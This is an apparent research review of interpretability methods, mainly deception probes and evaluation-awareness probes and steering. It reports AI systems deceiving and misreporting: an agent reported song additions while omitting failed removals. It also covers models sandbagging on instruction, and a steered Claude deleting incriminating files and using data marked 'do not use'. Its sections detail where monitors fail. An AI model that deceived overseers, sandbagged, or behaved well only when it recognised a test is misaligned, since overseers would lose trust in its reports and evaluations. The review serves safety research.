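Even when an intervention is well designed, several explanations may predict its results equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network to compute exclusive OR. The network had two hidden layers of three units, so it was small enough to check the possibilities systematically. They searched for circuits, which are parts of the network that can do the task when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did it perfectly. For each circuit, they could assign logical operations such as AND and OR to the units in about 536 consistent ways on average.

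They also started from two proposed algorithms and looked for units that could correspond to each algorithm's variables. They tested each match by patching those units and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Across the two algorithms, 159 matches scored perfectly. These matches give conflicting explanations of which steps the network carries out or where it does so, and perfect scores can't show which explanation is right.

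As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

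Exclusive OR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it places few constraints on an explanation. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which could rule out many alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their result may not carry over to larger models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears there needs to show why. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour. With that much left unexplained, several circuits could easily have similar scores.

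Some researchers accept several explanations of a model if each helps predict or control it. But if two explanations both succeed and only one includes a given feature, their success can't establish that the model uses that feature.

### How many interventions are enough

Interventions also give uncertain results because researchers can test only some possible prompts and replacement values. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated a published experiment in which a learned direction for sentiment had 109.8% of the effect of patching everything. Their estimate was 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the direction may not have had a larger effect than patching everything.

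Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to calculate such uncertainty for any test whose score lies between 0 and 1. If a researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, the average score is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when they look convincing, and the formula no longer holds if they do. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. The simplest version is wide, with a margin of about 0.07 after 2,000 tests. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary had a margin of about 0.005 in an experiment on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

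That experiment used the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. Asiaee ran the model on altered prompts, restored selected attention heads to their activations on the original prompts, and measured how much of the original preference for the correct name returned. Restoring three heads recovered 96.4% of that preference, and restoring thirteen recovered 97.2%. The wider intervals for these two results overlap, so a researcher using them couldn't conclude that the larger circuit was better. The scores are capped at 100%, so they can't show an effect larger than the original.

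These intervals apply only to the kind of intervention tested. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half of the units in one layer. The test replaced some of these units' values with values from another image and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer. The networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Both figures are accurate, but they don't establish how many units a fair test of the simplified network should replace.

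## Do deception probes read something the model uses?

A model's text may show no sign that it is misleading people, so researchers have tried to detect deception with probes on its activations. These probes take little compute to run, and some score almost perfectly on the data their designers chose. In only a few studies have researchers intervened to test whether the model uses what the probes detect, and what such a test shows depends on what the probe learned to predict.

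### Falsehood, instructions and intent

A deception probe could respond to a false statement, to an instruction to lie, or to an intent to mislead. These often occur together, but not always. A model that gets a date wrong says something false without intending to mislead. In a game of "wrong answers only", it follows an instruction to say false things without misleading anyone. A model can also mislead with true sentences. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user wanted, gave up on the removals, and then reported the additions without mentioning the removals.

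To build a truth probe, researchers feed a model simple statements about things like which country a city is in, and train the probe to separate the true ones from the false ones.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on the instruction instead. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The same factual sentence follows each of two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The researchers insert the sentence themselves and discard its last five tokens, so the probe is trained on activations from "The blue whale is the", before the sentence has become true or false. Since this text is identical under both prompts, the probe can only distinguish them by how the prompt changed the activations. These probes reached an AUROC above 0.96 on new cases, such as a model that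 conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test.

Natarajan and colleagues interpret such probes as detecting intent. They trained 2,000 of them in different ways and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. This shows how much the instruction matters, but an instruction is not an intent, and a model may not obey it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, works out how often the training label would match actual lying. If the two instructions are equally common, and the model lies at rate d_h under the honest one and d_d under the deceptive one, the label is right in this proportion of cases:

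½ × [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

If the model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 60% of the time under the deceptive one, one label in five is wrong about whether the model lied. Jayabahu also inserted replies that gave no answer at all, and probes could still distinguish the two instructions even though neither condition contained a lie.

Nobody can label intent directly, so benchmarks use a substitute. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers by four open-weight models, takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when it has no incentive to lie. It counts any statement that contradicts this belief as a lie. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but also misleading omissions like the one in the playlist report.

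### Detection results in 2026

Natarajan and colleagues applied the original prompts to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and got an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten data sets. On one where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, the score was 0.374, worse than guessing. The best single probe they could select in advance raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each data set raised it to 0.797, but they chose the prompts after seeing the results. Probes trained on part of a data set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Activations therefore differ between lies and honest answers within almost every data set, but the difference is not the same across data sets.

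In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an even larger contrast in Mistral Small 3.1. A logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model lied about itself to convince a user, but 0.13 when the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it could answer. In the second case, the probe usually ranked the honest replies as more deceptive than the lies. They conclude that the model represents these two kinds of lie in opposite ways.

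The wording of the replies may be a simpler explanation. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that 125 of the 139 lies in the Llama 3.3 70B version of this data set are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations, so a probe that responds to denials will do either very well or very badly, depending on whether it scores them high or low.

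Al Zami and colleagues removed this clue by comparing 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." They first tried directions based on the difference in a model's activations between playing deceptive characters and playing honest ones. On Llama, these did no better than random directions. They then built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, with the same denial inserted after each. This direction separated the lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth.

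The second direction comes closer to tracking whether the model knows the answer, which is what makes such a denial a lie. But a text classifier could also tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so their topics or phrasing may have contributed. Detection was still weak at the low false-alarm rates a monitor would need. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, none of their six detectors caught half the lies in any model.

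Zhang and colleagues tested probes on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They gave nine models everyday tasks involving email, shopping or music, and added pressures such as a conflicting order or a corrupted file. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of the agent's actions. It classified as deceptive 24.8% of runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra and none by Claude Opus 5.

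Outside researchers can't read Gemini's activations, so Zhang and colleagues fed its transcripts to an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model instead. The probe detected explicit false claims with an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent turns. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. GLM only read the transcripts, so the probe detected deception from activations that can't have contributed to Gemini's deception.

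### Honest text that triggers the probes

If probes respond to features that merely accompany deception, honest text with those features should trigger them too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, using two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes for Llama 3.3 70B. One was trained on the paired instructions, and the other on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts that lead the model to produce false or deceptive-sounding text when it is not trying to deceive anyone.

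| Honest situation | Example | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Calling the Mona Lisa "completely-underappreciated" | 87% to 100% |
| Wrong answers only | The Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87% to 100% |
| Counterfactual | A statement contrary to fact | 87% to 100% |
| Recital | An actor rehearses a student's false excuse | 87% to 100% |
| Medieval peasant | The human eye can see evil spirits | 96% for the role-play probe, 4% for the instruction probe |
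| Alien | A visitor from another planet describes Earth | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording an athlete's lie about an injury | Below 36% |
| Translation | Putting an employee's false excuse into Spanish | Below 36% |

The recital, paraphrase and translation sets all drew on the same collection of deceptive lines, so the lines can't explain why recital caused so many more false alarms. The exact rates are less informative because they depend on the threshold, and because the instruction probe was trained on unfinished sentences while its test scores were averaged over whole replies. Still, a probe that flags nearly all sarcasm is not detecting an intent to mislead.

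von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the features that earlier probes had learned instead. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each of which answered questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes told the true answers from the false ones fairly well. But the false answers always followed a character prompt and the true ones never did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt and tested the probes again.

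In another test, the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
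| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same text after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters who lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

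The last row is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data included questions where the model had been told to answer wrongly, so obeying meant saying something false. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the training data targeted that confusion. Its improvement on the character answers is better evidence, since those characters were not in the training data. Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

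The two stress tests use different definitions of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model playing a flat-earther as lying when it says the Earth is flat, because the default assistant would say otherwise and the claim could mislead a user. But Gupta and colleagues count a model playing a medieval peasant as honest when it says something false, because the prompt openly sets up the character. A probe that scored perfectly on one test would therefore make errors on the other. The new probe seems to detect falsehood well, so it would probably flag sarcasm too.

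### When the truth is also the expected answer

Jayabahu shows that training a probe only on honest behaviour leaves it unclear whether the probe has learned the truth or the answer the task calls for. In a simple game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be reading either.

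With rivals, the truth and the expected answer are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, the probe scored 0.006 for the truth at the final layer and therefore 0.994 for the expected answer. The truth could still be decoded from the same activations, on which a probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, though the prompt had stated the truth and this second probe may have read only a retained copy. A developer who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

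Jayabahu then steered along the probes' directions to see whether they affected the answers. Adding the more accurate probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in the reward-trained model. In a version that followed an instruction to deceive, Jayabahu varied the steering strength at layer 32. When the secret bit was 1, the more accurate probe's direction had less effect: the rate of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% along it, compared with 16% to 93% along the direction of the probe trained only on allies. The experiment can't show that either direction carries information about the truth to the answer, because the steering pushed every trial the same way and may only have favoured one answer over the other.

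*Rift* (2026) also found a direction that was better for detection than for control. It reports an AUROC of 0.93 for separating lies from honest answers, but adding the direction produced a specific false answer in none of eight trials at any layer or strength. At moderate strength, the model became unsure instead. Eight trials are too few to rule out a modest effect, since a method that worked a quarter of the time would still fail all eight trials about 10% of the time.

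Weak probes may be especially unlikely to find a direction that the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied a behaviour related to deception, in which a model gives in to a user and changes its answer. A direction that scored 0.632 predicted this significantly better than chance, but ablating it changed nothing. Ablating one that scored 0.710 also changed nothing, while ablating one that scored 0.778 lowered the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three results can't establish a threshold, but they show that statistical significance alone is a poor reason to expect ablation to have an effect.

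### Ablating the features a truth probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a truth probe in more detail. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe read the activation at layer 20 just before the reply and separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

To find out what the probe was reading, they split the activation into the features of a sparse autoencoder:

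activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

Each d_i is the fixed direction of feature i, and f_i is how active that feature is on the current input. Most of the f's are zero for any given input. If w is the probe's direction, the probe's score splits into one term per feature, f_i(w·d_i).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w·d_i, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The output ranking used the slope of the model's preference for "True" over "False" as the feature's activity changes. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance. The overlap was between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features.

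They then removed groups of features by subtracting their contributions from the activation. Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablation had not simply broken it. The next table compares removing groups of 16 features with removing the whole probe direction, and shows the proportional change in the probe's score after each ablation.

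| What they removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | Not reported |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the steepest effect on the output | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

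The features most aligned with the probe moved its score three times as much as the shared features did, but changed half as many answers. A feature can therefore strongly affect the probe's score without having much effect on the model's answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap was smaller: 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for those high only in the probe ranking.

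Alignment takes no account of whether a feature is ever active, and an inactive feature contributes nothing to the probe's score, so the 12% overlap does not mean that the model ignores 88% of what the probe reads. The slope is also a poor guide to what the model uses, since removing the features with the steepest slopes changed only 5.4% of answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, removing 16 of them had almost as much effect as removing the whole direction. This truth probe reads something that affects the output, but the alignment of its weights is a bad way to find it.

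The direction of the changes matters more for a claim about deception. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times. But "True" answers also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% of "False" answers.

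Removing these features lowered the model's accuracy at labeling statements "True" or "False" from 40.3% to 33.0%. If the features made the model lie, removing them should have raised its accuracy. The prompt told the model to answer wrongly, so the drop means it followed that instruction more often. The result supports the claim that the model uses these features to choose between "True" and "False", but not that it uses them to deceive.

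Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them makes the model more likely to answer "False". But the features could instead just favour the word "True". Researchers could distinguish these explanations by using the reply format from Jayabahu's game, where the model answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial. A feature that favoured one word could not then shift the answers consistently. Repeating the ablation with the model instructed to be honest would show whether any of the effect is specific to lying.

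The study covers one layer of one model, and the method fails if the autoencoder leaves out what the probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues tried it on a probe for code that cheats on its tests, and the autoencoder's features accounted for only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing features changed about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the original ones.

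### Does a monitor need to read what the model uses?

A developer who only wants to catch deception needs a probe that predicts it, whether or not the model uses what the probe reads. Zhang and colleagues' probe worked on the activations of a model that had only read the transcripts. Despite their criticisms, Gupta and colleagues accept that failing to steer with a feature doesn't refute its value for detection, and that evidence about behaviour alone can justify monitoring. They would require causal evidence only for stronger claims, such as a safety case that has to hold under new conditions.

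A feature that the model uses isn't necessarily good at detecting deception either. The shared features in Gemma affect its answer, but they push it towards "True" whether or not "True" is a lie.

Prediction is enough when the model stays the same, its inputs resemble those in the test, and the developer has measured the errors at a realistic rate of deception. The last condition is hard to meet because benchmarks contain far more deception than ordinary use probably does. Suppose one report in 1,000 is misleading, and a monitor catches 19% of these while flagging 1% of honest reports. In 100,000 reports, it would raise 19 correct alarms and 999 false ones. This could still be worthwhile if an alarm only leads to a closer look at the report, but not if it shuts down an agent.

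The reason a probe works affects whether it keeps working when inputs change. A probe that tracks obedience will predict lying well as long as the model normally answers truthfully when it obeys, but will fail once obeying means saying something false. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and match their probes to those. This is sensible if organisations can name the kinds in advance, but it gives no protection against kinds nobody thought of.

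Evidence that the model uses a feature would give a reason to expect the correlation to last. Suppose interventions across many kinds of prompt showed that the model can't produce a certain kind of lie without the feature. Then any new prompt that led to such a lie through the same computation would also have to involve the feature. But the model might have another way to produce the lie that the interventions never revealed. No experiment on deception probes has yet come close to showing that a feature is necessary in this way.

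Changes to the model raise a similar problem. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which deception probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 outside their training domain across four models after further reinforcement learning, which had not targeted the probes. Developers can retrain a probe after each update, but this makes the results harder to compare. In one of Jayabahu's tests, a retrained probe scored 0.080 and an older, unchanged one scored 0.986 on the same trials, although both had been perfect on honest examples. Keeping the old probe isn't always safer, since an unchanged probe fell to 0.282 on a different version of the task.

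Evidence that the model uses what a probe reads matters most when training rewards the model, intentionally or not, for avoiding the alarm. If the model doesn't use the signal, training can erase it without changing the deception, just as overwriting the idle unit in the adding network doesn't change the total. If the model needs the feature in order to deceive, training can erase it only if the model deceives less or comes to deceive in another way. Because the model might come to deceive in another way, even a feature it uses can stop working as an alarm, but that feature would be harder to remove than one the model never needed.

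## Do models use a representation of being evaluated?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but otherwise misbehaves in 10% of risky situations. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its testers will see misbehaviour in only 2% of tests. But if recognising a test makes no difference to its behaviour, the results are accurate however many tests it recognises.

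Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an outside evaluator, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention a later case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested. In both cases, the evaluators knew that the model could recognise tests but didn't know how much this affected its behaviour.

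### A probe with little effect on sandbagging

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for a representation of being tested in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked the model whether it was in a test, supplied the answer "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the average activations at the two answers as a direction. At layer 23, this direction separated test prompts from deployment prompts (ones that resemble ordinary use) with an AUROC of 0.816. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517.

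The probe therefore responds to more than length or punctuation, but it could still be responding to other aspects of format. It labelled some real users' questions as tests when they resembled benchmark mathematics problems. It also labelled every prompt in a collection about insider trading as a test, and 94% of those in a collection about deliberate underperformance. In these collections, it tended to rate conversations where the model acted deceptively as more test-like than honest ones, so it may also respond to deception.

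Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether steering along the direction could undo sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. They told Llama to sandbag on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy dropped from 58.6% to 15.6%. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each intervention recovered.

| Intervention | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|
| Steering along the probes' directions | Under 5% |
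| Steering with the best relevant autoencoder feature | 25% |
| Steering with a feature for Japanese emoticons | 22% |
| Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt | 83% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Llama doesn't use the representation to sandbag on these questions. This is plausible, because a model instructed to fail may not need to recognise a test. But the steering may also have been too weak, since they only tried strengths up to 1 along a normalised direction. The added sentence had an effect, so the model can respond to text about deployment, though perhaps without using the probe's direction. The 25% recovery is poor evidence of use, because a feature for emoticons recovered almost as much.

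### Separating tests from their format

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) first asked 37 open-weight models whether transcripts came from tests or from ordinary use. The best model, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

A model could distinguish tests from ordinary prompts by recognising only their format. Benchmarks often have lettered options and formal wording, while users tend to write casually. If 90% of the tests are in benchmark format and 90% of the ordinary prompts are casual, a detector that uses only format has an AUROC of 0.9.

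Nayan and colleagues therefore used Devbunova's earlier crossed design, in which tests and deployment prompts each appear in both formats. If each format is equally common in both groups, the format detector's AUROC falls to 0.5.

Most models did badly on the 5,733 crossed prompts. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both usually recognised tests in benchmark format, but they also labelled nearly all deployment prompts in that format as tests. Gemma 3 1B had the highest score, 0.622, but that was the best of 32 runs and may be partly luck. It also classified only 42% of the prompts correctly at the standard threshold.

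The crossed prompts also don't balance everything. Phi-4-mini scored 0.329, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance with this many prompts. The model must have relied on a cue that still differed between the two kinds of prompt but pointed the wrong way. So a high score could also reflect topic or difficulty rather than whether the prompt is a test.

These scores measure the models' answers, and a model may have information about the context that its answers don't show. Nayan and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 on the kind of questions Nguyen and colleagues had used. That was the best result from 1,107 layers in 36 models, and the average across all layers of the model that produced it, Llama 3.2 1B, was only 0.56. These questions also don't separate testing from format. On the crossed prompts, the best layers of ten Gemma models scored between 0.63 and 0.75, so probes may find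 some information beyond format, but much less than the 0.86 suggests.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the representation doesn't depend on format, because a logistic probe for Gemma 2 9B still scored at least 0.98 after they rewrote the questions, while the model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. However, the rewrites in this comparison added the same text to every prompt, such as an instruction to reply in a particular data format, so any difference in format between the original tests and deployment prompts would have remained. In Gemma 3 1B, some of the autoencoder features most aligned with the test side of another probe corresponded to digits and capital letters, which also suggests that format contributed.

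### Steering and the random control

Nayan and colleagues next steered Llama 3.1 8B at layers 4, 9 and 15 together. They used a direction based on the difference between test and deployment prompts, and compared it with a random vector of the same size. The table shows the results of steering towards "evaluation".

| Measure | No steering | Learned vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for identifying test transcripts | 0.676 | 0.552 | 0.685 |
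| Score for identifying test questions | −0.05 | 0.945 | −0.235 |
| Change in the success rate of harmful requests | 0 | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

The random control tests whether any disturbance of this size would have the same effect. Steering lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 3 percentage points, so it didn't simply break the model. The second row is hard to interpret because a score near 1 should mean that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, but Nayan and colleagues say the model labelled every deployment prompt as an evaluation.

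The contrast with the random vector disappears on the first measure when the steering is reversed, with the AUROC falling to 0.601 for the learned vector and 0.608 for the random one. The random vector also made the model label 85% of test transcripts and 79% of deployment transcripts as tests, close to the 85% and 83% that the learned vector produced when it pushed towards "evaluation". A single random vector can therefore have substantial effects by chance, so researchers need to compare the learned vector with many random ones to know how unusual its effect is.

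Random vectors are a lenient control, even if a researcher uses many of them. A random direction overlaps only slightly with most features a model uses, so steering with one mainly tests for general damage. To show that an effect is specific to testing, a researcher also needs to steer with meaningful but irrelevant features. Nguyen and colleagues' emoticon feature has no evident connection to testing, yet it would have passed a comparison with a random vector that had no effect.

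The number of layers steered may matter too. Steering one layer at a time changed the AUROC for transcripts by at most 0.017 in three other models. But since these were different models, the comparison doesn't establish that Llama needed steering at several layers.

The effect on harmful requests is the only one of the three that concerns conduct, and it goes against the usual worry. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply more often, and steering towards "deployment" made it comply less. By contrast, when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell from 18.0% to 13.2%. Telling them instead that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. The two statements may have had similar effects because both make a request seem more serious. The steering result may be specific to Llama, or the steering vector may represent something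 other than the presence of a grader.

### Talking about being tested

A model may mention a test or behave differently during one, and either can happen without the other. Heidari and colleagues studied models' mentions of tests, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether the model was dealing with a real user or an evaluator. In six open-weight models, the direction at the best layer distinguished honesty-benchmark prompts from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7.

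They then used GPT-5.4 to score how strongly each response to the benchmark suggested awareness of a test. A score of 0 means no sign, 1 a weak hint, 2 an explicit statement and 3 a statement that the model is adapting its answer. At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The mutual information between the probe's reading and this score was below 0.04 nats, or 0.06 bits. It couldn't have been large, because it can't exceed the entropy of the scores, which was only 0.32 bits for Qwen3 8B, for example. But random directions gave similar values, so the probe was little help in predicting which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

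Steering towards "evaluation" nevertheless made some models mention tests more often. At the best layer and strength, the average score rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. Steering the other way couldn't reduce the scores much because the averages were already below 0.1. Here again, a direction's potential influence is much larger than its influence in ordinary use.

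Olmo 3's developers released copies from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could repeat the experiment at each one. Steering had some effect even before the models learned to act as assistants. In the 7B model, the effect grew as training continued. In the 32B model, it was strongest at the start, weakened after the first round of assistant training, and partly recovered after training for reasoning. The direction changed during the first round of assistant training, then stayed almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between later stages, so a stable direction can have different effects as the rest of the model changes.

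A strength of 1 in these experiments adds a vector as long as the average activation, which is a large change. Qwen3 32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and its results varied irregularly between layers. Heidari and colleagues left the empty responses out of the averages. Counting them as 0 would have been misleading, but excluding them means the averages may cover only the prompts on which the model still worked.

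They used random directions to check the probe and its correlation with the scores, but not to check the steering. The results also have a simpler explanation than a belief about being tested. A direction built from phrases about evaluators might just make related words more likely, as a feature that makes the word "True" more likely can change an answer without representing truth. An average rise of 0.2 could also consist entirely of weak hints.

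Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, measured how steering affected both how often models mentioned a test and how safely they behaved. According to Nayan and colleagues, this steering raised the share of QwQ 32B's outputs that mentioned a test from 17.8% to 58.0%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 0.8%. Abdelnabi and Salem found that steering also changed safety behaviour, but differently in different models, so we can't tell from the change in mentions whether a model will behave more or less safely.

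### Suppressing the representation in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes the most direct experiments on conduct. Anthropic steered the model against vectors from contrasting prompts and from autoencoder features that seemed related to testing, while giving it opportunities to misbehave. The main test used 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, designed to tempt the model into acts such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

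| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering | Misbehaviour by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

On the honeypots, every vector made the model mention tests less often, but only some led to misbehaviour. Ten random autoencoder features of the same size reduced mentions less and produced no misbehaviour. These features are a stricter control than vectors of random numbers because they come from the model's own activations. This result makes it unlikely that disturbance alone caused the misbehaviour.

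In one honeypot, Claude normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. Claude deleted them when Anthropic steered against the difference between "testing" and "conversation", so the usual refusal may have depended on an unspoken representation of testing. But the steered model was unusual in deleting the files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its reasoning or put it into a state where it took whatever actions were available.

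Anthropic also steered the model during 50 longer conversations in which another model looked for bad behaviour. Suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" made several kinds of misconduct more common, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. In one conversation, Claude normally refused to train a system on private user data marked "do not use", but with the feature suppressed it used the data while stating that this broke the rules. In most of the additional misconduct, the model went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

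The rate of up to 9% on honeypots can't be read as the rate of misbehaviour in real use. Anthropic chose the steering strengths to produce visible effects without too much damage, and the 9% comes from the most effective vectors. Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. But if the same information remains in other directions, the experiment would underestimate how much the model relies on it. For the same reason, the zero on financial crimes doesn't prove that Claude would behave well there if it were certain the situation was real.

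Anthropic used 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model to check whether the features mattered without steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. This is consistent with the features playing a small role in ordinary behaviour, but the correlation could also come from a common cause. The earlier version was also more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably explains some of the improvement during training, but not all of it.

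Cards for later models report weaker or less detailed evidence. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the Claude Opus 4.6 card as reporting that suppression caused "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions from operators. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant evaluation awareness that it didn't always express.

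### A test, a fiction or a harmful request

If suppressing a vector makes a model misbehave, the vector may represent something other than testing. Honeypots are tests, but they are also artificial, suspicious and full of chances to do harm. A vector could reduce misbehaviour because it partly represents harm or ethics. Anthropic considers this unlikely because its contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and its chosen features don't appear to represent ethics. Both points support this view, but a prompt about testing can still activate ideas about good behaviour if the two often occur together in training.

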